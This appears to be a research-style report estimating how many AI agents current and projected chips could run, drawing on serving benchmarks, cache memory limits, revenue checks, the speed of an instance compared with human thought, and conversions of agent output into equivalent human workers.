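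These sessions are much longer than AgentPerf's. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that the first dataset came from 393 sessions and that the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. More than 95 percent of the input was already cached. At that rate, a request of median length needs prefill for about 7,000 tokens instead of 142,000.

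The saving depends on having enough room to store the caches. If memory for caches were the only limit, going from AgentPerf's mean of 27,000 tokens to 142,000 would cut the number of agents a GB300 can serve from 57.5 to about 11. Companies can move idle caches from high-bandwidth memory to cheaper storage and bring them back when the agent resumes. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested this with 512 active coding sessions on eight Nvidia B300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared flash storage for caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. The share of successful requests that got their first token within five seconds rose from 44 to 97 percent. Without the extra storage, 60 percent of the prefill work was reprocessing text from earlier in the session.

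A benchmark from the same family as AgentX shows how much memory capacity can matter by itself. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two racks that read memory equally fast. The GB300 rack has 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed, but it produced up to 2.83 times as much output on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis attributes the extra gain to the GB300's larger memory, which lets the chips divide prefill and decoding in ways that would not fit in the GB200's.

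Comparisons between chips also depend on the speed users require. On AgentX, at 160 tokens a second per user, Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for the GB300. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result when Nvidia published it. The ratio is a poor guide to how the two would compare at 20 tokens a second, where the older rack can use much larger batches.

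None of these tests checks whether the agents do good work. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that a serving benchmark measures speed, capacity and cost, and that checking whether an agent completes its task correctly requires a separate evaluation.

### Comparing one chip with another

Researchers usually calculate H100-equivalents from arithmetic speed, so a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) offers an alternative, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that by this measure a GB300 has about 25 times an H100's capacity for agents' work.

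The choice of unit can therefore change a count of agents tenfold. Suppose a company owns 400,000 GB300s. They match 1 million H100s in arithmetic speed, but they can serve as many agents as 10 million H100s. Multiplying the number of agents one H100 can serve by 1 million would count only a tenth of the agents the company could run, so the index expresses capacity in GB300-equivalents. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

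Capacity also depends on how chips are linked. The index gives a GB300 in a rack of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same type of processor. Eight chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro must each hold about 112 gigabytes of weights, while 72 chips hold only about 12 gigabytes each, which leaves more memory for caches.

The factor of 25 comes from a model of chip performance, and it is hard to reconcile with AgentPerf's measurements. An H200 has more memory than an H100, so the GB300's lead over the H200 should be smaller than 25-fold, but AgentPerf found a 41-fold lead. The H200's less refined configuration and the choice of an AI model that barely fits on eight H200s may explain some of the discrepancy. The multiplier for older chips is uncertain by at least a factor of two, though it is clearly well above 2.5.

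### Secret models, longer sessions and idle agents

All these figures are for open models, whose size and design are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer running costs from prices. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price as gross margin, while Moonshot sells Kimi at close to cost. If both guesses are right, a GPT-5.5 token costs 3.75 times as much to produce, and a chip that serves 50 sessions of Kimi would serve about 13 of GPT-5.5. If OpenAI's margin were 75 percent instead, the chip could serve about 27.

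Contexts are still growing. Some leading models already accept a million tokens, and Artificial Analysis plans to extend AgentPerf to that length. With a cache as compact as Kimi's, a million-token session would take 35 gigabytes, so each GB200 could hold about five. More would fit if new designs compressed the cache further, or if agents summarised their earlier work and discarded the original text.

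Agents also spend time waiting for tools, and the benchmarks cover only short waits. AgentPerf simulates delays of up to five seconds, with a median of about one second. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* gives a median output of about 150 tokens, which takes 7.5 seconds to write at 20 tokens a second. An agent with these median figures waits for tools about 12 percent of the time, not counting the wait for the first token. At 180 tokens a second, the same output takes less than a second, and the agent waits for tools more than half the time.

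Real tools can take much longer, as when an agent starts a set of software tests that runs for ten minutes. While the tests run, the agent uses none of the chip's arithmetic, but its cache still has to be kept somewhere. If agents spent nine tenths of their time waiting, a chip that can generate text for 50 agents at once could serve 500, provided the system could store the other 450 caches elsewhere and reload each one quickly.

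## How many agents the world's AI chips could run

The number of agents that could run worldwide is the number of AI chips multiplied by the number of agents each chip can serve. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated this total in an October 2026 report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, he found that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. His estimate for the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 1.9 billion.

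### From memory to agents

The calculation starts from high-bandwidth memory, because the supply of that memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye describe three steps:

1. Project how much high-bandwidth memory suppliers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. Work out how many GB300s that memory could equip.
3. Multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can serve.

Working backwards from the result gives a sense of the quantities. A GB300 holds 288 gigabytes. If each one serves 57.5 DeepSeek agents, the figure Nvidia published, then 1.9 billion agents need 33 million GB300-equivalents:

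**9.5 billion gigabytes ÷ 288 gigabytes per chip × 57.5 agents per chip = 1.9 billion agents**

If each chip serves 86 agents, as it could at 20 tokens a second, the same total needs only 22 million chips.

Chip sales provide a rough check on this estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, so buyers added about 13 million during 2025. The computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, buyers would add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The total for the three years would be 130 million H100-equivalents, or 52 million GB300-equivalents by arithmetic speed. This is higher than the earlier estimate of 33 million, as expected if newer chips have more arithmetic speed per gigabyte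 of memory, but it is the same order of magnitude.

The check also shows that nearly two thirds of the 130 million would come in 2027 alone. The chips sold by the end of 2026 could run roughly 12 to 61 million frontier agents.

Counting by memory assumes that a gigabyte in any chip supports as many agents as a gigabyte in a GB300, but in older chips it supports far fewer. An H200 has about half as much memory as a GB300, but it served only about a fortieth as many agents in AgentPerf. The conversion therefore overestimates the number of agents that H200s sold in 2025 could run by a factor of about twenty. It probably underestimates the number for chips newer than the GB300, and since most of the memory ships late in the period, the two errors may largely offset each other. The count also leaves out chips from before 2025, which amount to about 7 million H100-equivalents. If a GB300 can serve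 25 times as many agents as an H100, including them would add less than 1 percent.

### Where the frontier range comes from

Epoch AI names three inputs to the estimate: the supply of memory, serving benchmarks and the cost of an hour of an agent's work. Serving benchmarks such as AgentPerf cover open models like DeepSeek's but not Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so Epoch presumably uses the hourly cost for those. If an hour of a frontier agent's work costs thirty times as much to provide as an hour of a DeepSeek agent's, the same chips can run a thirtieth as many frontier agents.

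The published results imply that a frontier agent needs 11 to 58 times as much capacity as a DeepSeek agent. Part of that range comes from differences between models. Stewart (2026) charts five models in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the lowest count, at 30 to 60 million agents. With 33 million GB300-equivalents, each chip would serve one or two sessions of Fable 5, or about five sessions of the frontier model that needs the least capacity.

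Those ratios are much larger than the roughly fourfold difference in cost between a GPT-5.5 token and a Kimi K2.6 token. Fable 5 may be a much bigger model, or its agents may use more tokens per hour. But Li's costs may also include the seller's profit, as list prices do, and to the extent that they do, the frontier counts are too low. If profit made up half the price, the true number of agents would be double the count.

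### Working hours

An agent that runs without a break works 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so the frontier agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million of them. For comparison, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

The factor of 4.2 assumes that every agent has work to do at every hour of the week. People in other time zones would provide work for some of the hours when local users are away, and users can leave long jobs to run overnight. But if agents worked only while the people who started them were at their desks, the factor would drop to 1, and 171 million agents would work as many hours as 171 million employees.

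Nor do the hours measure what gets done, since an agent that spends the night on a program that doesn't work has logged as many as one that finishes the job. (Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI is an estimate of work, not hours, so it isn't comparable with the counts here.)

### Chips that are not yet running, or are busy with something else

Memory that a supplier has shipped still has to go into a chip, then a server, then a data centre with enough power. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of around three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year, but the full delay may be longer because chipmakers may record a sale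 before the cloud company has taken delivery. Because the stock is growing so fast, even a short delay leaves a large share of it idle. If the same share of the 2027 total were waiting for installation, the frontier range would fall from 33–171 million agents to about 20–137 million until those chips started running some months later.

What the installed chips do is a bigger question. Companies outside the handful of leading AI developers use a large part of them, and some of the leading developers' parent companies have other uses for theirs:

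| At the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Part for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | all |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | all |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | all |
| Google | about 5 million | just under half |
| Meta | 2.3 million | about half |
| World, sold | about 20 million | probably under half |

The figures for Google and Meta include chips that were still awaiting installation, and the division of both companies' chips is a guess. About half of Google's computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and serves Google's own models to companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose what appears in people's feeds, including on Instagram, with models built much like the ones behind chatbots. Elsewhere, chips run open models, generate pictures and video, and work on biology and robotics. Running 33 to 171 million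 agents would require the owners of all these chips to stop using them for anything else.

Li and Bye work through a case in which 20 percent of the computing power runs models for paying customers. They call this figure conservative, but it is close to an estimate based on how chips were divided in 2025. The five developers had roughly 35 to 45 percent of the chips in operation. OpenAI used about 44 percent of its own chips to run models that year, and if the others did the same, the five together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's capacity to run models. Cloud companies that host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may add up to 5 percentage points. Some of this capacity served ordinary chatbots, so the share for agents was lower.

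If 20 percent of capacity ran agents, the totals would be:

| Model | Agents on all the chips | Agents on 20 percent | Full-time employees with the same hours as that 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, low estimate | 33 million | 7 million | 28 million |
| Frontier, high estimate | 171 million | 34 million | 144 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 380 million | 1.6 billion |

With the installation delay as well, the frontier range at the end of 2027 would be about 4 to 27 million agents.

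The share could rise quickly, however. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the operating chips at the end of 2025, and both have been adding chips faster than the rest of the industry. In an illustration from Epoch AI, their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, so a joint share of 20 percent doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. The two companies can also take over chips that others have already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

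### How fast the capacity is growing

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 percent of it, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

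Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, which together have the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of all the AI computing power the world had bought by the end of 2025. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

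The number of agents the world's AI chips could run is growing faster than the chips' computing power. At the yearly rates in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 4.6-fold for agents and 2.6-fold for computing power, the number of agents doubles in five and a half months and computing power in nearly nine. Over two years, the number of agents would grow 21-fold and computing power 7-fold. The extra growth came from chips with more memory and faster links between them, so it will continue only if each new generation brings a similar improvement. These figures are for a fixed model, and companies that switch to a more demanding one use up some of the gain.

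A lack of money may slow growth before technical limits do. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of the American economy. Epoch AI calculates that once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer expand by taking a larger share of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep up their fourfold annual growth. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for some years.

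### The falling price of the same performance

Better models and software also let the same chips do more. In *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Stewart reports that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall in the price of lithium batteries.

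If the whole fall in price came from needing less computing, and the chips' running costs stayed the same, the same hardware could run 13 times as many agents of a given quality each year as the year before. The 33 to 171 million agents as good as the best of 2026 would become 430 million to 2.2 billion a year later. That is too optimistic as a forecast, because some of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware and perhaps from lower profits. The trend may also be different for office work, which is harder to score than mathematics problems and games.

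The number of agents running the *best available* model need not rise like this. Developers tend to use part of the savings to run larger models that reason for longer, which is why Fable 5 can take up dozens of times as much capacity as DeepSeek V4 Pro. So it is much easier to defend a forecast of billions of agents that match today's best model than a forecast of billions that match the best model of their own year.

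### How many agents are running now

Agents already account for most of the work that AI companies' chips do for customers. Quilici and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that long agent sessions dominate the traffic, and that in April OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. But the agents were mostly rereading text they had already seen, so the fivefold difference in tokens is a poor measure of how many agents there were or how much they wrote.

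Use inside the AI companies is growing even faster. Epoch AI found that the value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, measured at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five employed Americans said AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

Revenue gives a rough estimate of how many frontier agents are running for customers. Li and Bye calculate that if 20 percent of the projected chips served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Stewart's newsletter puts annualised revenue in October 2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Their combined $105 billion is 2 to 4 percent of the projected sum, so at the same prices it would pay for 2 to 4 percent of the 7 to 34 million agents, or roughly 130,000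 to 1.4 million running day and night. The real number could be higher, because subscribers often get more use for their money than customers who pay by the token, and the developers' own agents bring in no revenue. It could also be lower, because much of the revenue comes from ordinary chatbot use.

The same comparison casts some doubt on the capacity estimate. If sales follow the trend and installation takes one quarter, about a fifth of the projected chips were running by October 2026. By Li and Bye's method, those chips should have been earning $500 billion to $1 trillion a year, five to ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned. Sales by Google and others would close part of the gap, and free users, subscriptions and cheaper models probably explain more of it. But real data centres may also serve fewer agents per chip than the benchmarks do, in which case the estimate of 33 to 171 million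 agents is too high.

### Shortage now, perhaps a glut later

Idle chips probably don't explain the low revenue, because buyers are competing for chips. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in May, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated the world's capacity for running models and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Demand for chips still exceeded supply in mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

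The price of an hour on a chip can rise while the price of a model's answer falls, because each hour now yields many more answers of the same quality. The shortage changes who gets the best models. Epoch AI expects the price of access to them to rise for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models. These are improving quickly enough that those users may notice no decline. A shortage of this kind pushes the population of agents towards the DeepSeek end of the range, with many cheap agents and relatively few expensive ones.

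It is much less certain that there will be work for all the agents that the chips of 2027 could run. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and Li and Bye calculate that it would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if that continued. Their 20 percent case would require 2.6 to 5.3 times as much. If 7 to 34 million agents worked every hour of the year, each would have to bring in between $9 and $92 an hour, depending on which ends of the ranges are combined. Customers already pay people that much for skilled work, but they would have to find tens of billions of hours of it a year that agents can do well enough, while the price of any given level of performance falls by almost half every quarter.

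## How fast one instance works compared with a person

The value of an hour of an agent's work depends partly on how much one instance gets done in that hour. Forecasters often express this as a multiple of human speed, dividing the instance's rate of producing text by a person's rate of doing something comparable. The instance's rate is easy to measure because its text comes out token by token, but the person's rate is harder to settle because a person types, talks, reads and thinks at different speeds, and nobody can observe thinking directly.

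### Human yardsticks

Most comparisons measure speed in words per minute. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) collected several human rates for a forecast of AI models in 2030. People speak at about 160 words a minute and read at about 300. They can follow speech at two to three times the normal rate, or about 400 words a minute. For thinking, Steinhardt used 380 words a minute, from Korba's study of inner speech, the silent talk many people notice in their heads. Epoch AI used the same figure to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy.

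At three quarters of a word per token, 380 words a minute is about 8.4 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis tests agents at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, which are about 2.4, 7 and 21 times that rate. Other measures of human speed give very different multiples. The typing speed used here is for an advanced typist and comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*.

| What the person is doing | Words per minute | Multiple at 20 tokens a second | At 60 | At 180 |
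|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 120 | 7.5 | 23 | 68 |
| Speaking | 160 | 5.6 | 17 | 51 |
| Reading | 300 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Thinking, in clipped inner speech | 380 | 2.4 | 7 | 21 |
| Listening | 400 | 2.3 | 7 | 20 |
| Thinking, expanded to full sentences | 4,200 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The two rows for thinking come from the same study. Inner speech tends to consist of a word or two standing for a full sentence. The lower figure counts only the words that occur, while the higher figure counts the full sentences. By the higher figure, an instance producing 60 tokens a second is slower than a person. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the other rates were between 300 and 400.

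Inner speech is also hard to time. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) found that people produce full sentences faster in their heads than aloud. But the participants timed themselves, and the researchers wanted physical measurements to confirm the result.

Nedergaard and Lupyan report that adults' experience of inner speech ranges from near constant to nonexistent. They compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The group with little inner speech did worse on tests of verbal memory and rhyme, but the amount of inner speech was unrelated to how well people switched between tasks. The rate of inner speech can't measure the speed of thought in general, because someone who thinks without words has a rate of zero words a minute.

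Zheng and Meister avoid words and measure information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A typist who produces two five-letter words a second therefore works at 10 bits a second. Other activities give similar figures:

- about 5 bits a second for memorising strings of ones and zeros
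- 12 for inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded
- 18 for memorising the order of a pack of cards
- 28 to 45 for reading

These rates count only choices that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. The rates also exclude the thinking behind a choice. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 equally likely moves produces 5 bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per second.

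Converting an AI model's output to bits doesn't solve the problem either. At one bit per character, an instance generating 60 tokens a second produces about 225 bits a second, or 23 times the human figure of 10. The multiple is the same as for typing because the calculation uses the same typist.

Steinhardt points out that a person's words and a model's words also represent different amounts of work. A model's words may be finished code or an argument with references, which would take a person much longer to write than to think. But models are often wordy, so each word may contribute less.

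### What "50 times human speed" means

Dean expected the AI researchers of late 2027 to work at 500 words a second, which he called 50 times human thinking speed. This assumes that people think at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute. The same AI would be 79 times as fast as a person using Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute, and 400 times as fast using Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute. Dean's detailed table has a lower AI speed of 430 tokens a second, which is 32 times human speed by his own figure and 51 times by Epoch AI's.

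In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimates that powerful AI will absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he repeated the estimate in January 2026. The range comes from AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. A person takes 100 seconds to read a 500-word page, about 50 times as long as the AI, and about four minutes to type it, or 12 times as long. But 500 words in 20 seconds is only about 4 times Epoch AI's rate for human thought, so the range fits reading and writing much better than thinking.

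Speeds measured in 2026 are mostly near the bottom of Amodei's range, or below it, when compared with human thinking at 380 words a minute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered about 35 tokens a second in May, which is 4 times the human speed. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips delivered 32 to 161 tokens a second in MLPerf tests, depending on the load, which is 4 to 19 times the human speed.

A model's speed can also change after its release. According to a comment on Steinhardt's forecast, one version of GPT-4 ran at around 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release and later at 1,200. By Epoch AI's measure, it fell from 6 times human speed to 2.4 times. OpenAI may have begun serving more users on each chip.

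### What extra speed costs

A company can make an instance faster by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read for every token. But the chips must combine their partial results several times in each layer of the model, and this takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, begins with a simple version of this trade-off:

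**time per token = time for one chip to read all the weights ÷ number of chips + time for the chips to exchange results**

For Llama 3 70B, a single H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights. The time for exchanging results grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. Erdil's formula gives the following speeds for one session:

| H100s working together | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
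|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the instance slower, however much the company is willing to spend.

Faster memory doesn't speed up a model proportionally, because it doesn't shorten the exchanges. Groq's specialised chips keep the model in fast memory on the processor itself. They could read memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100, but in 2024 Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the quickest one on Nvidia chips. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. Dean puts its memory speed at about 5,800 times the H100's, but it has only 44 gigabytes of that memory, so a large model has to be divided among several of these chips.

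The highest speeds also require very small batches, which waste most of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Erdil's more detailed model includes two ways to serve DeepSeek-V3, a predecessor of V4 Pro, on H100s. The cost-effective arrangement uses 54 chips to serve 247 sessions at 116 tokens a second each. The fastest uses 14 chips to serve a single session at 215 tokens a second. Each chip produces about 530 tokens a second in the first arrangement and 15 in the second, so a token costs roughly 35 times as much for less than double the speed. Across the five models Erdil examines, the cost-effective speed is between half and two thirds of the maximum.

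Smaller increases in speed are much cheaper, and customers seem to want them. To match the prices and speeds offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token is worth about eight times as much to a customer when it arrives twice as fast.

Steinhardt's forecast is more optimistic about very high speeds. Its rule is that a company can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, and total output falls only fivefold. Chips that run 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed could therefore run 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. (Steinhardt's example has 360,000 copies at that speed, which would take 25 times as many chips.) Erdil agrees that such a trade would be possible if exchanging results took no time, but on the H100 the time it takes limits the speedup to well below 25-fold.

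Dean gives a similar choice for 1,000 of the specialised chips he expected an AI company to design by 2027:

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Few fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Each fast copy works 30 times as quickly as a slow one but uses chips that could run 440 slow ones. Even this assumes that links between the chips cause no delay. The company could also split its chips, running 220,000 slow copies on half of them for routine work and 500 fast copies on the other half for urgent work.

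Speed has grown much more slowly than the number of copies. Erdil compared three generations of Nvidia chips, ending with the H100, and found that each raised the speed available at a given cost per token by about 25 percent. The world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. Larger models also offset some of the gain in speed because, as a rule of thumb, a model that uses all its parameters for every token runs half as fast when it is four times as large. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the effects of larger models and faster chips on speed had so far roughly cancelled out.

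### Why speed and number are not interchangeable

Nine instances producing 20 tokens a second write as much in total as one producing 180. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step takes 6,000 tokens, and no step can start until the one before it is finished. A slow instance needs five minutes for each step and over eight hours for the task, while the fast instance finishes the task in 56 minutes.

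Adding eight more slow instances doesn't get the task done any sooner, because each step still has to wait for the one before it. If there are nine such tasks, the slow instances can work on them in parallel and finish them all after eight hours and 20 minutes. The fast instance can do them one after another and finish the last at the same time, with the first ready more than seven hours earlier. The fast instance can therefore match the total output of the slow ones on separate tasks and finish a chain of dependent steps sooner.

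Several slow instances have an advantage over one fast instance when the work involves waiting. If each task includes a day-long laboratory test, nine instances can wait for nine tests at once. A single instance that finishes each task before starting the next must wait nine days, however fast it writes. It can avoid this only by keeping several tasks open at once, and each open task takes up memory.

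Counts of human-equivalent workers often leave out how fast each instance works. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers counts many slow instances the same as a few fast ones if their total output is equal, and Epoch AI acknowledges glossing over how fast the systems run. Research projects differ in how far they can be divided among workers, and 7 million workers would be of limited use to a project that needs one long chain of reasoning.

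### From fast text to finished work

An instance that writes seven times as fast as a person thinks may not finish a task seven times as soon. The time it takes depends on how much it has to write and how long it has to wait:

**elapsed time = tokens written one after another ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting**

Much of what a model writes may be reasoning that the user never sees. If an instance generates 60 tokens a second and writes 6,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 400-token answer (about 300 words), the user waits 100 seconds for the first word and has the full answer after about 107. The user therefore receives about 170 words a minute, close to the speed of ordinary speech.

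An AI instance can take longer than a person to finish a whole task. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 60 tokens a second, writing that many in sequence takes between 28 minutes and 4.6 hours, so comparing times on the same task is more informative than comparing words per minute. MIT's *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which the researcher De Varda gave people and reasoning models the same problems. He timed the people to the millisecond but measured the models' effort in tokens, a count that doesn't change when the same model runs on faster chips.

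Tool calls add waits that a faster model cannot shorten. In a typical turn of AgentPerf's coding sessions, raising the model's speed from 20 to 180 tokens a second makes the writing nine times as fast but the whole turn less than five times as fast, even without counting the wait for the first token.

In a large software project, writing the final text may take little of the total time. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines, and the move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. At a guess of ten tokens a line, a program of that length is about 5.4 million tokens. One instance at 60 tokens a second could write that in 25 hours, while an advanced typist would need about 70 eight-hour days to type it. Most of the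 11 days must therefore have gone on other work, such as reading the old code, revising drafts, running tests and waiting for the engineer's decisions.

Eleven days is still very fast for a project of this size, but software suits AI well because a computer can run most of the tests. Amodei writes that in biology, growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and trials on people often take years. Suppose a project needs four months of thinking and eight months of experiments that must be done one after another. An AI that thinks 20 times as fast as a scientist would finish it in a little over eight months, and one that thinks 100 times as fast would finish only about five days sooner.

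Amodei nevertheless thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. He also expects AI to find ways around some of the delays, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

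People can also slow down a fast instance. Steinhardt guessed that a model of 2030 could do several days' worth of human work before someone had to check or redirect it. If that means three eight-hour days, a model working at 5 times human speed needs a check about every five hours, and one working at 125 times needs a check about every 12 minutes. If each check takes an hour and the model has to wait, the faster model is idle more than 80 percent of the time.

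## Converting agents into human workers

Converting agents into human workers requires an exchange rate, which is how much AI must run to do one hour of a person's work. In October 2025, Epoch AI applied several rates to OpenAI and got estimates from about 100,000 to 80 million workers. The estimates count only work on tasks that AI could already do, so they don't mean that OpenAI could have replaced that many employees.

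### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

The calculation starts with the number of tokens that GPT-5 produced in a day. Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways:

- OpenAI's inference chips could carry out about 10²⁵ operations a day, if they ran at 5 to 30 percent of their maximum speed. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
- ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed average of 4,000 tokens each. Customers' own programs, which call the model directly, added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion.

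Together these gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion a month that summer, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

The number of workers then depends on what one worker is worth:

| One worker equals | Calculation | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day (human thought at 380 words a minute for eight hours) | 19 trillion ÷ 240,000 | 80 million |
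| 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day (what GPT-5 used on a day's worth of software tasks) | 19 trillion ÷ 8 million, or ÷ 0.8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second (a guess for the human brain) | 10²⁵ ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 10¹⁵ | about 100,000 |

The figure of 80 million depends on the assumption that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. The software figure avoids this assumption because it is based on finished work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour a human expert would need, and Epoch AI multiplied this by eight to cover a working day.

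Epoch AI combined the two token-based conversions because it did not know how many human tokens one GPT-5 token replaces, which varies by task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while doing the same job, but it usually needed more on METR's tasks. The combined median was 7 million workers, which implies about 340,000 tokens per hour of human work.

The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 400,000 workers to around 300 million. Most of that width comes from the inputs already given. Pairing 100 trillion tokens a day with the thinking rate gives about 400 million workers, and pairing 10 trillion with the most demanding software rate gives 1.25 million.

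It is also unclear what the 19 trillion tokens included. An average of 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, much longer than an ordinary chatbot reply, so it must include hidden reasoning or text that the model read. The chip-based estimate can't separate reading from writing either, because both take about the same number of operations per token. If half the tokens were text the model read, and METR's tasks were measured by what the model wrote, the software-based count would be double what it should be.

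### Why the brain gives such a low count

The brain-based figure is 60 to 70 times smaller than the median of 7 million. This is partly because the calculation runs each simulated brain for 24 hours a day, while the token-based workers work eight. With eight-hour days, the same chips would equal about 350,000 brains, or a twentieth of the median.

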